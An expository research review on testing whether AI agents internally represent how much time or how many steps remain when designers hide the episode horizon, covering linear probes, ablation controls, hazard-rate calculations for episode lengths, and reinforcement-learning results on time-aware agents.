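# Testing whether AI agents internally represent how much time or how many steps they have left

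## Hidden horizons, and what it means for an agent to represent time left

An AI agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step, such as a controller for a simulated robot or a language model that edits files and runs commands. An *episode* is one run of the agent from start to termination, and the *horizon*, T, is the total number of steps in the episode. Some settings instead count seconds or tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An agent with access to the horizon can behave differently near the end, so some designers hide it. *Horizon concealment* means designing training so that the agent cannot tell when the episode will end. Concealment fails if information about the true remaining time reaches the agent by a route the designer overlooked, which is called *horizon leakage*. Researchers can check for leakage by examining the agent's behaviour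 or the numbers inside its network. No published study appears to have looked inside an agent whose designers deliberately hid the horizon in training. Existing studies provide evidence about parts of such a test, in agents ranging from small ones that learn by trial and error to large language models.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an episode can last exactly T steps, end early when the agent signals completion or reaches a terminal state, or continue until tokens, API calls or clock time run out. An end that comes from outside, such as a step cap, is an *imposed limit*. An end that the agent brings about itself is a *self-chosen stopping point*. The distinction is a little less clear for language models, because a model finishes an answer by emitting a special end token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the model's own policy then determines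 the length of the episode, which is not set in advance.

Knowing when an episode will end can change an agent's best action, because most actions have later consequences and the last one has none. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) gives a very simple example. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every further step. If the episode lasts T steps, the best policy is to stay in A for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one. An agent that has no access to the time cannot learn this policy, and the best it can do is never jump. An *endgame effect* is a change in behaviour caused by expecting the end to be near.

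Repeated games have the same structure. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The argument fails without a commonly known last round. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an error on this point. Its first version wrongly scored the language models' cooperation against the prediction for a known horizon, when the models had seen the current round number but not the total of 15.

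Designers usually hide the time limit from an agent because it may not apply after training. Frequent resets expose the agent to varied situations, but the finished policy may have to run indefinitely. When Pardo and colleagues gave a simulated one-legged robot the time left as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which gained distance but ended in a fall. That strategy suits a race, but not a robot that should keep hopping. Experimenters also hide the end so that all games can share one stopping rule without the players facing an announced last round. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, the code stops every game after at most 10 periods, while the prompts describe the number of periods as unknown.

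Leaving a time limit out of the prompt is not enough to hide all information about time from an agent. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write game-playing programs under unannounced time caps, with no stated budget and no clock. Fragments of clock information still turned up in 95 of the 101 sessions they audited. These could indicate how much time had passed but not how much was left, because the caps stayed secret. Only one agent reasoned about absolute time, and it did not do so in deciding when to stop. This is weak evidence that the agents were indifferent to time, since the transcripts omit most of the models' private reasoning.

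### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a software project. The harness, the program that runs the agent, stops it after 100 steps. The agent's plan, whether written out or only implicit in its network, is to finish at step 60. At step 30, four of the ten tests that were failing now pass. At step 50, the agent discovers that its main fix has broken another module, and its expected finish moves to step 85.

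| Quantity | At step 30 | At step 50, after the setback |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, t | 30 | 50 |
| Remaining time under the imposed limit, T − t with T = 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Distance to the self-chosen stopping point | 30 | 35 |
| Fraction of the task done | 4 of 10 tests | 3 of 10 tests |

Elapsed time and time left under the cap change by one at every step, whatever the agent does. The other two quantities depend on the work and can go backwards. Horizon concealment is about the time left under the cap, but any of the other three quantities can be mistaken for it.

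When the cap never changes, elapsed time can be mistaken for time left. If every episode is capped at 100 steps, then the number of steps taken, t, determines the number left, 100 − t, so anything that reveals one also reveals the other. Pardo and colleagues make the same observation from the agent's side, noting that when the limit is fixed, an agent needs only the elapsed time, which it can count for itself.

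Researchers who label data with "steps left" without specifying the endpoint can mistake the agent's self-chosen stopping point for the limit imposed on it. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) capped agents at 160 turns on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues to fix, and the average run lasted between about 12 and 63 turns, depending on the model. A probe trained to predict the steps left in runs like these would learn mostly about when the agent finishes and almost nothing about the cap. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) avoid this confusion by specifying the endpoint. Their target is the number of tokens until a language model ends its own answer, and they discard every answer that reached the cutoff because its natural length is unknown.

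In many experiments, some runs end when the agent reaches a limit and others end when the agent decides to stop. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), each agent had a budget of 5 million tokens. Of 60 runs, 21 ended because the budget ran out, and 39 ended because the agent marked the task complete. One of those 39 agents stopped with a partial result and nearly 4.95 million tokens unused. Ending a task early with enough budget left to continue is called *premature wrap-up*. This agent stopped because it had concluded that its workload contained 49 items when it contained millions, so the early stop is not evidence of how much time it thought it had left.

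Fraction done is the subtlest of these quantities. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, tried to read task progress from inside a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They used successful demonstrations and labelled each moment 1 − t/T, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. This labelling makes the share of time left equal to the share of the task left on a successful run. On failed runs the two differed, because time kept passing while the decoded progress fell behind the pace of a typical success. That lag would be expected if the probe were reading the scene (the knife is still not in the bowl) rather than a clock. The model's inputs also don't include a clock.

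### Reading a number out of a network

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of intermediate numbers, its *activations*. Most language models are transformers, in which every token position has a vector that runs through all the layers, the *residual stream*. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own results to it:

h(layer) = h(previous layer) + attention output + MLP output

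Attention fetches information from other positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the information at one position. Both add their output to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer is the encoded input plus everything the earlier layers have added, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. If a transformer keeps something like a count of its steps, the stream is the obvious place to look for it.

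The standard instrument is a *linear probe*, a linear regression or classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's frozen activations:

prediction = w·h + b

Here h is the activation vector at one step, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To probe for remaining time, a researcher records h at every step of many episodes, labels each step with the true T − t, and picks the w and b that give the smallest error. The probe is then scored on held-out episodes. All steps of an episode, and preferably all episodes of a task, have to stay on the same side of the split, because neighbouring steps of one run are so alike that a probe could do well by recognising the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses linear probes to predict whether an agent's run will succeed, and splits its data by task. Probes are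 kept linear because a more flexible one might compute the answer itself from weak cues.

A good score can still have a dull explanation, so researchers add further checks.

- A *baseline* predicts the same quantity without the activations, for instance from the turn count alone, and shows how much the activations add.
- A *shuffled-label control* fits the same probe to randomly reassigned labels, and shows how well it can do through flexibility alone.
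- An *ablation* removes the probe's direction from the activations, replacing h with h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w, and tests whether the behaviour depended on it.
- A *steering* intervention adds a multiple of the direction, h + αw, and tests whether pushing the reading up or down moves the behaviour.

A *positive control* is a condition in which the effect should appear, such as an agent with a countdown in its prompt. If the test doesn't detect the effect there, failing to detect it in other conditions is only weak evidence that it is absent.

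Baselines and shuffled labels help to establish that a quantity is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can read it. Ablation and steering test whether it is *used*, meaning that changing its representation changes behaviour. Either can be true without the other. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count up to ten objects in simple pictures. They fitted probes for the count at different depths, and also copied activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed to match (*activation patching*). In the final layers, probes on the image patches that held an object recovered the total count more than 90% of the time, but swapping those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches recovered the count much less well, but swapping the activations flipped the answer.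 *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also reports that removing features that a probe shared with the model flipped the model's output substantially more than removing equally many features that only the probe relied on.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) presents evidence that language models writing multi-step code repeatedly compute the goal and the progress made so far, and pick the next operation by comparing them. The causal evidence is strongest for the goal, since intervening on what the model reads about it redirects the next action. The models seem to recompute the goal and progress each time rather than carry a running tally forward. An estimate of time left could likewise exist only when a decision calls for it, in which case a probe at the wrong token would miss it.

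Interventions also have limits as evidence. Merzouk and colleagues lengthened and shortened a model's answers by steering, but they note that this does not show that the model uses its length estimate when it isn't steered. Showing that requires ablation or patching. But Barez and colleagues warn that if ablating a direction changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy of the information.

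### Three questions about time left

Asking whether an agent "knows" when its episode ends runs together three questions that need different evidence:

1. Does the agent's internal state carry information about the true remaining time?
2. Does the agent hold any estimate of the remaining time, even a wrong one?
3. Does that estimate affect its actions?

The second question is about the *horizon estimate*, the remaining time that the internal state implies, whether or not it is correct. Small changes to the coding agent's set-up can make the answers differ.

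Suppose every episode is capped at 100 steps, nobody mentions the cap, and the agent's log numbers its steps. The activations will very likely encode the step number, t. A probe fitted to the remaining time, 100 − t, will then score well, because 100 − t is a linear function of t. The activations therefore carry information about the true time left, but the agent may only be tracking the step number, without estimating when the episode will end. One way to check is to announce a cap of 200 and look at step 30 again. An estimate of time left should be higher than before, while a step count should be unchanged.

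Now suppose the cap is random, drawn so that the *hazard* (the probability that the episode ends at the next step, given that it has not ended yet) stays constant. The number of steps taken then gives no information about how many remain. But if the agent was trained earlier under a cap of 40, its internal state at step 30 may still imply that about ten steps are left, and it may start tidying up. A probe for the true remaining time would find nothing, even though the agent has a wrong estimate that changes its behavior. A designer who hid the horizon to prevent endgame effects was worried about the third question, whether an estimate of time left affects what the agent does. Hiding the horizon resolves only the first, whether the agent represents the true remaining time.

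An agent may carry a horizon estimate over from training into settings where it no longer applies. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2026), a web-browsing agent trained with a limit of five steps often ended its runs prematurely in evaluation, where it could have taken many more. A leftover horizon estimate would explain this, but so would a habit of short runs, and the behaviour alone is not enough to tell which is correct. Models often give wrong estimates when researchers ask for them. Lin and colleagues had five models state, at each turn of recorded runs, how much budget they still needed. In all twenty pairings of model and environment, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. However, a model that gives an estimate on request may not have held one beforehand.

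In a third variant, the harness prints the step number and the cap at every turn. The agent's estimate is accurate and moves when the announced cap moves. But the agent still follows its plan, stops around step 60 when the tests pass, and behaves the same after the estimate is ablated. On these runs, the first two answers are yes and the third is no. The same estimate might strongly affect behavior on a run that reaches step 95, and an ablation tested only on easy tasks would miss that effect.

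Agents can also act as if they had a budget when no one has found an internal estimate of one. In Huang and Xiao's sessions, agents that never saw evidence of having solved the task tended to stop at a transcript length typical of their model, from about 102,000 tokens for Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6-sol, though no one had given them such a budget. Huang and Xiao call this budget a predictive description and do not claim to have identified a mechanism inside the models.

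## How much elapsed time reveals about a hidden horizon

An agent with no clock and no stated limit may still be able to count its steps. How well that count predicts the remaining time depends on how the designer chose the episode lengths. An *ideal observer* knows the rule for choosing lengths, sees only the step count, and makes the best possible prediction from the two. If a probe predicts the remaining time no better than the ideal observer does, the agent may only be counting. Pardo and colleagues' clockless agents saw just the current state, so they couldn't count steps, and timeouts looked random to them.

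Let S(t) be the probability that an episode lasts longer than t steps. The hazard after t steps and the expected remaining time both follow from it:

hazard(t) = 1 − S(t + 1) / S(t)

E[T − t | T > t] = (S(t) + S(t + 1) + S(t + 2) + …) / S(t)

The condition T > t means that the episode has not ended yet. The second formula sums the probability that each future step happens. The next step is certain, the one after it has probability S(t + 1)/S(t), and so on.

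### Four ways of choosing the length

The table applies the second formula to four designs, all with an average length of 95 to 101 steps.

| Length of the episode | Expected steps left at t = 40 | t = 100 | t = 140 | t = 200 | t = 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 60 | ended | ended | ended | ended |
| Uniform on 51 to 150 | 60.5 | 25.5 | 5.5 | ended | ended |
| Constant hazard of 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
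| Constant hazard of 0.01, cap at 300 | 92.7 | 86.6 | 80.0 | 63.4 | 18.2 |

If every episode lasts 100 steps, the hazard is zero until the last step and then one. Any probe v·h + c that predicts elapsed time also gives a probe for remaining time, −v·h + (100 − c). The two probes use the same direction with the sign reversed, so they make errors of the same size on held-out episodes, and ablating one ablates the other. Collecting more episodes of the same length therefore cannot distinguish them.

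Changing the limit separates elapsed time from remaining time. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) allowed its coding agent at most 60 turns in training and 150 in evaluation. The shorter limit was meant to save money, not to conceal anything. At turn 40, the agent had at most 20 turns left in a training run and 110 in an evaluation run. A probe that had only learned to subtract the turn number from 60 would still output 20 in the evaluation run, so it could be detected by its error of 90 turns.

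Drawing each episode's length uniformly at random from 51 to 150 steps is an obvious but poor way to hide when the episode will end. During the first 50 steps the episode cannot end, and the expected remaining time falls by one per step, as it does with a fixed length. After that, the hazard (the chance that the next step is the last) is 1/(150 − t), because 150 − t equally likely endings remain after t steps. It is 1% at t = 50, 2% at t = 100, 10% at t = 140 and 100% at t = 149.

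Psychologists know this effect from experiments in which people wait for a signal after a variable delay. *Outlines of a multiple trace theory of temporal preparation* gives the example of a signal that is equally likely to come at any of four moments. The hazard, which is the chance that the signal comes at a given moment if it hasn't come already, rises from 1/4 to 1/3, 1/2 and then 1. In *Tracking Temporal Hazard in the Human Electroencephalogram Using a Forward Encoding Model*, the experimenters call a uniform distribution of 25 delays "nonpredictive" but still expect people's anticipation to rise as they wait.

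The same four numbers apply to a method for training language models. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give a good answer whenever someone cuts its reasoning short. The method scores the reasoning as if a budget of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 tokens had applied, and one version weights the four equally. The budgets were not meant to be hidden, and the reasoning itself could run to 8,000 tokens. But if a designer used the equal-weight version to hide a horizon, an ideal observer would expect a budget of 5,000 tokens at the start and could rule out another budget at each mark. Once the reasoning passed 6,000 tokens, the observer would know that the budget was 8,000.

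A constant hazard is the only rule under which counting is useless. If the episode ends with probability 0.01 after every step, then S(t) = 0.99^t, and the formula for the expected remaining time becomes

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / 0.01 = 100

whatever t is. An episode that has already lasted 500 steps is unusual, but its expected remaining time is the same as that of an episode that has just begun. The rule produces a *geometric* distribution of lengths, with many short episodes and a few very long ones.

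Constant hazard also removes the incentive to act differently as steps pass. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards, designers often multiply a reward n steps ahead by γ^n, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1. *Reinforcement Learning (2024)* interprets this as a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons (2025)* states in a lemma that maximising the undiscounted sum of rewards over a geometrically distributed number of steps is exactly the same problem as maximising discounted rewards forever. An agent facing a hazard of 0.01 therefore has the same objective as one in an endless task with γ = 0.99, and that objective is the same at step 10 and step 1,000.

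For other distributions, *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths (2023)* replaces γ^n with the probability that the episode lasts until the agent collects the reward. If lengths are uniformly distributed, the effective discount gets steeper as the episode goes on. An agent that can count steps then has a reason to favour quick rewards late in the episode, even though it doesn't know exactly when the episode will end.

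### What a cap does

No episode can run forever, so a constant hazard always comes with a cap. Economists met this problem when they tried to imitate endless games in the laboratory. Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich objected in 1997 that a supposedly fixed stopping probability must eventually rise to 1, because play cannot continue beyond the time available (reprinted in Mitzkewitz, *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination*, 2018). They instead used a game with an announced length of 20 rounds.

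Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reply that the objection applies only if players are certain that the game must end by a particular moment, and are still certain just before that moment arrives. This is a good reply for people in a laboratory, who have only a vague idea of when the session must end, but it is weaker for software, where the cap is often an exact number in the code and an agent may have reached it many times in training.

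AI agents usually face several limits at once. *SWE-Master (2026)* describes training a coding agent with limits of 5,400 seconds, 150 turns and 108,000 tokens, any of which could end a run. After each turn, a message from the environment gave the number of turns left, but not the seconds or tokens. An observer who counts only turns can tell that a token limit is getting closer, but not exactly how close it is, because turns differ in length.

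Language models also have a *context window*, the maximum amount of text, including their own output, that they can take into account at once. Anthropic's Claude models have windows of 200,000 or 1 million tokens, depending on the model. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, generation stops when it reaches the limit. The company also offers automatic summaries of the earlier conversation, which let generation continue past that point, but any limits on time and money still apply.

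With a hazard of 0.01 and a cap at 300, the sum for the expected remaining time has only 300 − t terms, which gives

E[T − t | T > t] = (1 − 0.99^(300 − t)) / 0.01

The cap makes little difference at first. A new episode has an expected length of 95 steps instead of 100, and only about 5% of episodes reach the cap. But the expected remaining time falls to about 63 steps at t = 200 and about 18 at t = 280, because the cap rules out long continuations. The hazard, or the chance of ending at the next step, stays at 0.01 until the last step, so an observer who tracked only the hazard would not notice the cap approaching.

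A designer can weaken this effect by moving the cap further out. With the same hazard and a cap at 1,000, ten times the average length, only about one episode in 23,000 would reach the cap. The expected remaining time would stay above 99 steps until about t = 540, and fewer than one episode in 200 lasts that long. Raising the cap adds few steps to the total because long episodes are so rare. However, the calculation covers only the random ending, and a context window that fills up after 300 steps would still act as a cap at 300.

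### The score a probe has to beat

Under a constant hazard with no cap, the ideal observer has no reason to change its guess from one step to the next. If researchers score a probe by its average absolute error, the best constant guess is the median, and Merzouk and colleagues use a constant median as a baseline for this reason. Let R be the remaining time, p the hazard and m the median. Half of all remaining times are longer than m, so 0.99^m ≈ 0.5, which gives m ≈ 69. The average error of that guess is

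E|R − m| = m − 1/p + 2(1 − p)^m / p ≈ 69 − 100 + 100 = 69

The guess and its error are nearly equal because (1 − p)^m is about one half, so the other two terms cancel. Guessing the mean of 100 would be a little worse, with an average error of 73. These errors are large because the remaining times vary widely, with one in ten longer than about 229 steps.

If researchers score by squared error instead, the best constant guess is the mean, which has a root-mean-square error of about 99.5 steps. The ideal observer scores zero on the share of variance explained.

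In the other three designs, counting the steps taken helps predict how many remain, so a constant guess is too easy a baseline to beat. The next table compares the constant guess with a guess based on counting, using the absolute error averaged over every step of every episode.

| Length of the episode | Error of the best constant guess | Error of the ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 25 | 0 |
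| Uniform on 51 to 150 | 29.3 | 20.9 |
| Constant hazard of 0.01 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Constant hazard of 0.01, cap at 300 | 55.4 | 53.9 |

A probe with an average error of 22 steps on episodes with uniformly distributed lengths beats the constant guess by a quarter. This is not good evidence of leakage, because an observer with only a step counter would do slightly better. A straight-line regression on the step number is not a safe substitute for this ideal observer, because the best prediction falls by 1 per step up to t = 50 and by 0.5 per step after that. A network could easily represent that bend, so a probe could beat the straight line without any leak.

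In the capped design, the overall average error could hide an agent that tracks the cap accurately over its last 50 steps. Counting steps improves that average by only a step and a half, since most of the data come from early in episodes, when the cap hardly matters. But at t = 280 the episode has an 83% chance of running to the cap, and an observer who guesses that 20 steps remain is off by less than 2 on average. Researchers should therefore also report the error by step number. They also need to recompute the constant baseline with the cap in place, because a probe with an error of 56 beats the uncapped baseline of 69 but does no better than a constant guess under the cap.

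These figures are long-run averages, and a few very long episodes can shift the result on a small test set. Merzouk and colleagues deal with this by fitting the constant median on the same held-out answers they use to score the probe, which gives the constant its lowest possible error. A fixed-step test goes further by comparing only activations from the same step number, so the elapsed step count is identical in every run.

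### When the agent can end the episode itself

The calculations so far assume that something outside the agent ends the run. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning (2021)* warns that a constant hazard may describe termination poorly when it depends on the agent's situation or actions. This is normally true of coding agents, which can submit their work at any time. Early in the training that *SWE-Master* describes, about 20% of runs hit a limit, which suggests that the agent ended most of the others.

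Suppose the hazard is 0.01 and the agent always submits at step 30. At step 20, the episode will last at most ten more steps, and a guess of ten has an average error of less than half a step. A probe could match this by reading the agent's plan to submit. It would then easily beat the 69-step baseline without containing any information about the hidden limit.

A designer who draws the limit before the episode starts can avoid this by labelling each step with the time left until that limit, even in runs where the agent stopped first. If no information about the limit leaks to the agent, its decisions are independent of the draw. The time left then has the same geometric distribution at every step the agent reaches, and the 69-step baseline applies again. No run has to be discarded, because the designer has a recorded limit for each one.

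Keeping only the runs that the limit ended would be a mistake, because it would select for short limits. If an agent submits at step 30, the runs kept are those with a limit of 30 or less, so a probe could do well on them just by predicting small numbers.

Training can build limits into an agent's habits, and labelling by the drawn limit doesn't remove that influence. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes ThinkPrune, a method that gives no reward to any answer longer than a cutoff and tightens the cutoff over several rounds, so that the model learns to reason more briefly. *SWE-Master* gave a correct repair the full reward if the agent submitted it voluntarily and half if a limit forced the submission. Under rewards like these, an agent can learn to finish before it would usually reach a limit, without having information about the limit in a particular episode. A probe for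 the drawn limit would then do no better than the baseline, even though training with limits had changed when the agent stops.

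## Reinforcement-learning agents with and without a clock

In 2018, Pardo and colleagues trained the same algorithms with and without the remaining time as an input. They call this input *time-awareness*. Harada had shown in 1997 that it matters in time-limited problems, but reinforcement-learning researchers had largely overlooked it since, even when designing popular benchmarks.

### States that differ only in the time left

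Many reinforcement-learning agents learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of the total reward still to come from a given situation. If the episode has a fixed time limit, that total depends on the time left. An agent with a clock can learn a separate value for each situation and number of remaining steps. Without a clock, situations that differ only in the time left look identical to the agent, so it has to give them the same value. This is called *state-aliasing*.

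The two-state example of the agent that can stay or jump into a trap, which Pardo and colleagues call the Last Moment problem, has an exact solution. Jumping with k steps left earns 1 and then costs 1 on each of the k − 1 steps that follow, for a total of

1 − (k − 1) = 2 − k

A jump is therefore worth 1 on the last step, 0 with two steps left and −1 with three. Waiting carries no penalty, so the best policy is to wait until the last step (k = 1). An agent that cannot tell how many steps are left has to jump with the same probability p at every step. If T = 3, its expected total is p((1 − p)² − 1), which is never positive, so its best policy is never to jump. The same holds for longer episodes. Pardo and colleagues state the result for every T above 1, but T = 2 is a small exception, since jumping with probability one half at each step earns 0.25 on average.

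In the Two-Goal Gridworld, the missing clock damages learning itself. One corner of a grid pays 50, the opposite corner pays 20, each move costs 1, and the agent has three steps. The agents kept a table of values and updated each entry from the value of the next cell. With a separate table for each time step, an agent learned to walk to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise to stay put. Without the time, the values of cells not next to a goal settled at

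v = 2/3 × (−1 + 0.99 × best neighbouring v) + 1/3 × (−1)

The cell next to the larger goal is worth 49, and the formula then gives about 31, 20 and 12 for cells two, three and four moves away. Every episode starts with three steps, so the agent can't reach the goal from four moves away and the correct value there is 0. The agent sets off anyway and loses 3 in reward. A learning method that uses complete returns instead of the values of neighbouring cells would avoid this error. The best policy doesn't require a clock, because the starting cell determines whether to move, so good behaviour in this task is not evidence that an agent has one.

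The Queue of Cars is a better test because the best action can depend on how many steps are left, even when the car's position is the same. The car has to reach an exit nine slots away. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of advancing it, while overtaking has an 80% chance but also a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit, and the other 10% of overtaking attempts leave it where it is. On the last step, overtaking is better, at 80% against 50%. With two steps left, it is better to stay in the queue first and overtake only if necessary, which succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking straight away.

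Agents with a clock learned to adjust in this way, but agents without one could only learn a fixed mixture of the two actions for each position. That mixture varied with the random seed. Researchers could test other agents the same way, by holding the situation fixed, varying the time left, and checking whether the action probabilities change.

### A dive and a falling value estimate

Pardo and colleagues then trained simulated robots with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, using ten random seeds per task. The clock was a single extra number, scaled between −1 and 1. It made learning better and more stable on many of the tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, agents with and without the clock often performed equally well at first, but those without it fell behind later. As they improved, they survived until the time limit more often and so encountered more of the inconsistent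 returns that the limit causes. Without discounting, training agents that had no clock often failed completely.

Only agents with the clock made the one-legged Hopper dive at the end of its 300 steps, a move Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". When future rewards were not discounted, the Hopper without the clock learned to stand still and collect the bonus for not falling over.

In another task, InvertedPendulum, the agent balances a pole for up to 1,000 steps. If it earns 1 per step and never drops the pole, the true value with k steps left is

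1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(k − 1) = (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

or simply k if there is no discounting. The value estimate of the agent with the clock fell along these curves as the episode went on. The clockless agent learned a roughly constant value.

The dive and the falling value estimate are both signs that an agent represents its horizon, the first in its behaviour and the second in its value function. The value estimate can show this even when the agent has no reason to act differently, as when a pole needs the same care at step 10 and step 990. Researchers can also read the estimate directly, without training a probe. But discounting means that a distant ending barely changes the value. With γ = 0.99, the true value is about 100 with 1,000 steps left, 99.3 with 500, 63 with 100 and 10 with 10, so even an agent that tracked time perfectly would give a nearly flat estimate in the first half of the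 episode. An estimate can also fall because the pole is tipping over, so researchers have to compare similar situations at different times.

The agents with a clock received the remaining time as an input, so their results are best used as positive controls. The flat estimates from the agents without a clock are less informative, because those agents had no memory to count with.

### Taking the limit out of the learning target

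For tasks that should continue past the time limit, Pardo and colleagues propose *partial-episode bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping means building the learning target y for one state from the reward r and the estimated value of the next state, s′:

y = r, if the environment itself ended the episode, for instance because the robot fell

y = r + γ v(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit

If a Hopper earns 1 per step and γ = 0.99, hopping forever is worth 100. When the algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending, the target on the last step is 1. With bootstrapping, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as on any other step. The limit then doesn't affect the target, so the agent has no incentive to prepare for it.

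A Hopper trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. In a fuller comparison with 300-step training episodes, bootstrapping also clearly beat standard PPO. In the gridworld, the agent trained with bootstrapping learned to head for the larger goal from every cell, which is the best policy when time is unlimited.

This distinction later became part of standard software. Gym, a widely used library of training environments, once marked the end of an episode with a single flag, *done*. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four tutorials for a common algorithm handled time limits correctly in July 2022. Gym version 0.26 replaced the flag with two, *terminated* for real endings and *truncated* for external cut-offs. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement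 Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets episodes run past their nominal limit until the missing rewards have little effect on the return. An extra 459 steps would keep the error in the return below 1 for every state before the nominal limit, if rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

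Training methods for language models differ in how they treat runs that are cut off. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026), which trains research agents, stops bootstrapping only at a true ending and doesn't count a full context window as one. Other methods score a cut-off run as a failure. *SWE-Master* reports that coding agents initially received no reward if they ran out of budget before submitting, although about 24.3% of those runs had fixed the issue. Rewards fell and training eventually collapsed, so the developers forced a submission at the limit. Because scoring cut-off runs as failures can teach an agent to finish early, an audit of horizon concealment should cover the reward rule as well as the prompt.

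A common remedy is *overlong filtering*, which ignores the reward of answers that hit the length cap. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, explains that the cap may have interrupted sound reasoning in these answers. Filtering removes the penalty for hitting the cap, but training may still favour short answers because all the answers that count ended before the cap.

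### Running an agent past its training limit

The Hopper kept hopping for a million steps, 5,000 times the length of its training episodes. This is strong evidence that it had not learned a harmful endgame, such as a dive at step 200, but it is not evidence that the agent had no clock. A Hopper with a perfect step counter would also have kept hopping, because bootstrapping had removed any reason to stop. Its value estimate would probably have stayed flat too, since the learning target no longer depended on the time left. The better reason to doubt that Pardo and colleagues' Hopper had a clock is that it had no memory. Even that is not conclusive because, as they point out, observations can contain clues to the time, such as how far a robot has travelled.

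An agent's failure past its usual episode length is just as hard to interpret. *Recursive Decoding* (2022) examined an LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next, as it generated output sequences. The states clustered by time step, but beyond the 15 steps covered in training they moved into an unfamiliar region and stayed there. So a network can fail past its usual length because its step counter has gone out of range, even if it doesn't represent that the episode will end.

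Training data can produce early stopping too. The web agent in *Thinking vs. Doing* often quit early after training with a five-step limit. It learned only from its successful runs, and most tasks needed around six steps, so training rewarded only unusually fast runs. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), longer training horizons made command-line agents more persistent, sometimes too persistent. On one task, the agent with a 16K horizon took 23.1 rounds per run and succeeded in three of eight attempts, while the 8K agent took 13.0 rounds and succeeded in five. Eight attempts are too few to say much about success rates, but the wider pattern suggests that the training horizon can affect when an agent stops even if the agent doesn't represent a deadline.

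Researchers can also lower the turn limit. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the advantage of agents trained with reinforcement learning shrinks, and may disappear or reverse, as the limit falls. These agents may have been pacing themselves for a longer episode, or they may have learned slower methods.

### Looking for a clock inside the agent

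An agent with memory can count its steps. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* describes an external time limit as unknown to the agent, which is plausible for an agent without memory. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small agents to find and pick up a red ball in a grid world where they could see only the area in front of them. Episodes stopped after 32 steps, and training bootstrapped at that limit, as Pardo and colleagues recommend. An LSTM agent did far better than memoryless agents, but not once the memoryless agents received the step number as an input.

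| Agent | Success without the step number | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0% | not tested |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Memoryless network of the same size | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| Memoryless network a quarter of the size | 61.9% | 90.7% |

A linear probe predicted the step number from the trained LSTM's state with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.84. The step number could not be predicted from the current observation or from the LSTM whose state was erased. The same LSTM before training gave an R² of 0.52, because a recurrent state drifts as inputs accumulate. A score of 0.5 on a recurrent agent might therefore reflect nothing the agent learned, so a test for leakage needs the untrained network as a baseline.

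This is the closest existing result to a probe for remaining steps, but it doesn't show that the agent expected the episode to end. Because the cap was fixed at 32 steps, a probe can't distinguish elapsed time from remaining time. The reward for picking up the ball also fell with every step, so elapsed time would have mattered even without a cap. Since training bootstrapped at the cap, the falling reward is a more likely reason than the cap for the agent's internal clock. Reveron-Fonseca did not test a reward that doesn't depend on time.

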